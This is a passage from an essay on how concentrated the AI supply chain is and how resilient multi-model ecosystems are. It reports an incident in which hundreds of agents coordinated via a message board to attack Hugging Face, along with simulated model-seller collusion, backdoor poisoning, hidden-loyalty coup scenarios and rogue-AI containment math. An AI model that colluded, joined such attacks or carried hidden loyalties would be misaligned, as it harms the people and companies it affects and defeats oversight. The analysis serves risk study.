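OpenAI operated all of these agents, so the failure didn't require an open ecosystem with many owners. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. A single operator can see what all its agents are doing, but only if someone monitors them.

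The attack was real, but the agents were not in ordinary commercial use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That claim comes from the company responsible, and even if it is correct, the safeguards might detect an attack without stopping 700 agents in time.

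### Copies of one model or a mixture?

About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents may have cooperated because copies of the same model respond to things in the same way, but the cooperation included both models. Training could explain it equally well, since one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The percentages don't show which model was more willing to join, because they also depend on how many copies of each found the message board.

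Few experiments vary the mix of models while keeping everything else the same. Lee's does, and so does the main experiment in *Institutional AI*, in which pairs of sellers run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. An instruction not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Both experiments suggest that a buyer can't rely on a mixture of models to prevent collusion, though both are simulations with at most four sellers.

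There is even less evidence on whether different models misunderstand one another more than copies of the same model do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that interactions between agents could eventually outnumber those that involve people. In one of its tests, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each instruction is harmless, but the agents can't all carry out their instructions on the same program. Researchers could repeat this test with models from three companies, but they would also need to test three copies of each model for comparison.

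## Does an ecosystem of many models spread power?

An insurer that uses models from four companies can be easier to disrupt than one that uses a single model. If each model handles a different step of a claim and can't do the others, any of the four companies can stop the work. If each company has an independent 5 percent chance of cutting off service in a given year, the chance of at least one interruption is about 19 percent. If two of the companies instead supply interchangeable models for one step, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 percent. But if both models run in the same cloud, and the cloud company also has a 5 percent chance of cutting off service, the chance of losing both rises to just over 5 percent.

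Power in an ecosystem depends less on the number of models than on who can refuse a supplier's terms, replace the supplier or switch a system off. If a thousand chatbots are built on one company's model, that company has power over all of them unless their makers can switch to another company's model.

### From chips to applications

Nvidia has the biggest share of the market for AI chips, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. US Justice Department officials have examined whether Nvidia unfairly offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment. An investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but such an offer would tempt customers only if they had trouble getting enough chips elsewhere. AMD and Google offer alternatives, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures advanced chips for them and for Nvidia, using machines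 that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon took 29 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. All three also develop AI models and own stakes in other companies that do, so a customer may be buying cloud services from a competitor of its model supplier.

The base models come from more companies, but far fewer than one would expect from the number of models. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to NVIDIA, and many of them are retrained versions of models from a few families. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family alone.

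Hugging Face is an unusually important marketplace for open models, with more than 18 million users and 200,000 companies. Developers can publish a model elsewhere, but fewer people will find it.

Applications are the most varied layer, and an ordinary company can build one, but their owners have ties to the other layers. SpaceX owns the Grok models and a coding tool that also offers Anthropic's Claude. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Anthropic is therefore SpaceX's supplier, customer and competitor. Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Counting companies overstates how many are independent enough to refuse one another's business.

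### One model under many products

A product can depend on another company's model in several ways. SpaceX's coding tool, called Cursor until November 2026, sends some requests to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI can raise the price or stop serving them.

Cursor also built a coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* attributes this claim to a congressional report. Moonshot can't withdraw a model that Cursor has already downloaded, but Composer 2 may have inherited Kimi's faults. A programmer who used Composer 2 to check code written by Kimi might think the two models were unrelated.

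Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI used outputs from OpenAI's models to train its own. This is called distillation, and the insurer could use it to train its small models. The resulting models run without OpenAI, but OpenAI says xAI broke its terms of service, so the insurer should check whether its own contract allows distillation.

### OpenAI and Cursor

The programming tool Cursor became popular partly because users could choose among models from several companies, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains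 that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms.

Programmers had about eleven weeks to prepare. They could switch to Claude or another model inside Cursor, install OpenAI's own coding extension, or connect Cursor to an OpenAI account and pay separately. The last option would let them keep OpenAI's models in Cursor, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that it wouldn't work with autocomplete, background agents or several other features.

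Cursor's co-founder said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of user traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss of those models, and an average doesn't show how the loss affected a team that relied on OpenAI for its hardest work. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), so most users had a good alternative.

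The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without naming a new cutoff date, and on 2 December the two companies agreed to keep OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that OpenAI gained stronger protections over how its models and their outputs can be used.

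It is unclear whether competition forced OpenAI to reverse its plan. TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in an expensive product. Neither company has confirmed this, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that they did not disclose the financial terms. The programmers had alternatives, which limited how much they could lose, but they took no part in the negotiations, and the two companies decided whether they would lose access to the models.

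### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. According to the-geek.ru's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify its users' nationality (Pygas, 2026, *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*).

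The government was reportedly worried that certain prompts could make Fable 5 reveal information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a limited way around its safeguards, and that a demonstration had shown only minor, known flaws. The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

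People who used Claude through Anthropic's own products could start a new session with another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Software that called Fable 5 directly stopped getting answers, according to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) on the Estonian site am.ee. A company that had already tested another model could switch its software over within minutes, but one that had written all its prompts and checks for Fable 5 had to test a replacement while its work waited. Few companies can have depended heavily on a three-day-old model, however.

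The replacement's owner also mattered. Opus 4.8 was enough to keep most work going, but it also came from Anthropic. A contract with OpenAI would have protected a customer against an order aimed at Anthropic, but OpenAI is also subject to American law. Anthropic warned that the same standard could stop every new release in the industry. A downloaded model on the customer's own computers would have kept working, though it probably would have performed worse than Fable 5. A British minister responded by raising technological sovereignty and pointing to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

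The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to improve its detection of risks, cooperate on new releases and report malicious activity, according to Politico. Anthropic began to restore Fable 5 on 1 July, about 18 days after switching the model off.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027. It has promised that Hugging Face will continue to support every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that developers won't need Nvidia's chips to use it.

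Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that the owner will be able to see which models are becoming popular and which datasets people download. Nvidia could use this information to design its next chips before its competitors knew what developers wanted. It could also make Hugging Face work slightly better with Nvidia chips, which would be hard to prove. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. HotHardware's *It's Official* recalls that Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue called "concentration of power" the biggest risk in AI before he agreed to sell.

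Nobody has lost access, so users still have time to prepare. A company can copy the models it needs to its own computers, and a developer can publish on several sites. These precautions protect them from a change in Hugging Face's rules, but they don't reduce dependence on Nvidia, because people who download open models usually run them on Nvidia's chips, as Fortune notes.

### Models that nobody can recall

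Open-weight models are the best protection against losing a supplier, because users can keep running a model they have downloaded. Suppliers routinely withdraw hosted models, even without a dispute. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists the original GPT-5 family among the models that OpenAI planned to retire on 11 December 2026. From 1 December, Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model automatically. If an insurer's software used Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would still run, but the new model might make different mistakes, so the insurer would have to repeat its tests.

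Open-weight models also limit what proprietary suppliers can charge, and they let outside researchers examine a model without its owner's permission. According to Fortune, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an industry letter claiming that open-weight models also strengthen safety and cybersecurity. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, though it may still be correct.

Governments can make this protection less useful. Cursor told congressional investigators that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The investigators' report recommends banning these models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Under such a ban, a contractor could keep its copy of Kimi but couldn't use it for federal work, even if the government were its main customer.

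The same features make a dangerous model hard to control. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra layers that block or redirect sensitive requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. If Anthropic published the parameters, anyone could run the model without those layers. People can also retrain a model to remove refusals it learned in training. An order like the one in June would achieve little once thousands of people had copies.

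In 2025 OpenAI tested this danger before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the model to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks. It still did worse than OpenAI's proprietary model o3, and it was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. This was good evidence that gpt-oss would add little danger, but it doesn't show how dangerous a future release with Mythos 5's abilities would be.

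Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on data from which much of the text about biological threats had been removed. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than models with ordinary safeguards. But they could still use the information if somebody put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might get around the protection.

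People can do harm with a proprietary model too, but its owner can intervene. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed had Chinese state support had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. If the group had used a downloaded model, no supplier could have seen what it was doing or stopped it.

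The danger a release adds depends on what is already available and how well people have prepared. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best proprietary ones, so defenders may have about that long to prepare for a new ability before anyone can download a model that has it. This is enough time to fix a popular web browser, but hospitals can take years to replace old equipment.

### Would other AI systems contain a rogue one?

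Some people hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check, because all the others would resist one with harmful goals. In his 2019 report, Drexler argued that a well-prepared world with very capable security services need not be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent that appears later. These services could look for weaknesses in software, design protective equipment and watch for attacks.

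Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed something similar under the name "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. His examples include air filters, early detection of new diseases and software with machine-checked proofs of security. In 2025 he criticised *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a leading AI system takes over, for giving that system enormous new powers while leaving everyone else's defences much as they are.

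Critics reply that attacking may be cheaper than defending. An attacker needs one way into a network, while its owner has to protect them all. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the rogue system's share of all AI resources, *k* the amount defenders must spend to counter each dollar of attack, and *w* the share of the defenders' resources that actually works. The defenders hold out while

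k × s < w × (1 − s)

Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems and one goes rogue, so *s* is 0.1. If all the defenders work, they hold out as long as defence takes less than nine times the resources of attack. If the rogue is a single leading system with 60 percent of the resources, they hold out only if defence takes less than about two-thirds of the resources of attack (*k* below about 0.67). The argument therefore holds only if there are many systems of similar strength, which would no longer be true if one company pulled far ahead through automated research.

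It also needs defenders that don't fail together. Suppose defence takes five times as many resources as attack. Nine working systems out of ten are enough, but the defenders lose if a shared flaw disables half of their resources. If that half joins the rogue instead, *s* rises to 0.55, and the defenders lose even if defence takes no more resources than attack. Most of the agents that found the message board in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack, though almost all were copies of one model. Agents from different companies might have been less likely to join, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

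Buterin's physical examples partly avoid this problem. An air filter works the same whether or not the AI systems in the building share a flaw, and people can install it before they know which system might attack. Software defences depend more on AI, and somebody still has to pay for both kinds of defence years in advance.

Besides defence, Buterin suggested in January 2025 that, as a last resort, large AI installations use chips that need new signatures each week from three international bodies. If any one body refused to sign, all the chips would stop, so the bodies could not switch off one company's rivals while keeping that company running. Getting every country to accept such chips would be difficult. But the proposal divides control over the switch without letting any of the bodies use it to gain an advantage.

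### Seizing power with a leading system

People can use AI to take power even if the AI never goes rogue. Anyone who seizes a country needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this old safeguard. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group may no longer need their consent.

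The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A company's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass on this hidden loyalty when it helped train its successors. Or a small group could have sole access to a system far better than any other at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Competing suppliers help most when the danger is one group having sole access to an AI system, because a rival with a similar system could expose or resist that group. They help much less when models are openly loyal to one person. An army that uses models from five companies is no safer if all the models follow the president's orders without question. When the loyalty is hidden, the number of separately trained base models matters more than the number of products. If a hundred government offices use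 retrained versions of one compromised model, its hidden loyalty could be in all of them.

Nobody knows how easy it would be to build such a loyalty into a model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding 250 malicious documents to the training data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than making them pursue a secret goal for years.

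Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful AI abilities. A court or a legislature with its own capable AI could check what the executive was doing. These measures would not stop the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because competing companies could all stop needing people without anybody seizing power.

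Wider access also makes misuse more likely. If each holder of a dangerous ability has an unrelated 1 percent chance per year of misusing it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10 percent with ten holders and close to certainty with a thousand. But a single holder who misuses the ability may face no resistance, so one coup could do more lasting damage than many smaller attacks. Which danger is greater depends on the ability. Helping more people find security holes helps attackers but also lets software owners repair their software, while helping more people design a deadly virus does little to protect anyone from one.

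Anthropic planned to limit Mythos 5 to vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, a compromise that lets some defenders prepare without giving everyone the model. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and in June a single government was able to exclude every foreign national. Institutions outside the United States would need a comparable model from another country, or one they had already downloaded, to check what an American company or the American government did with its own.
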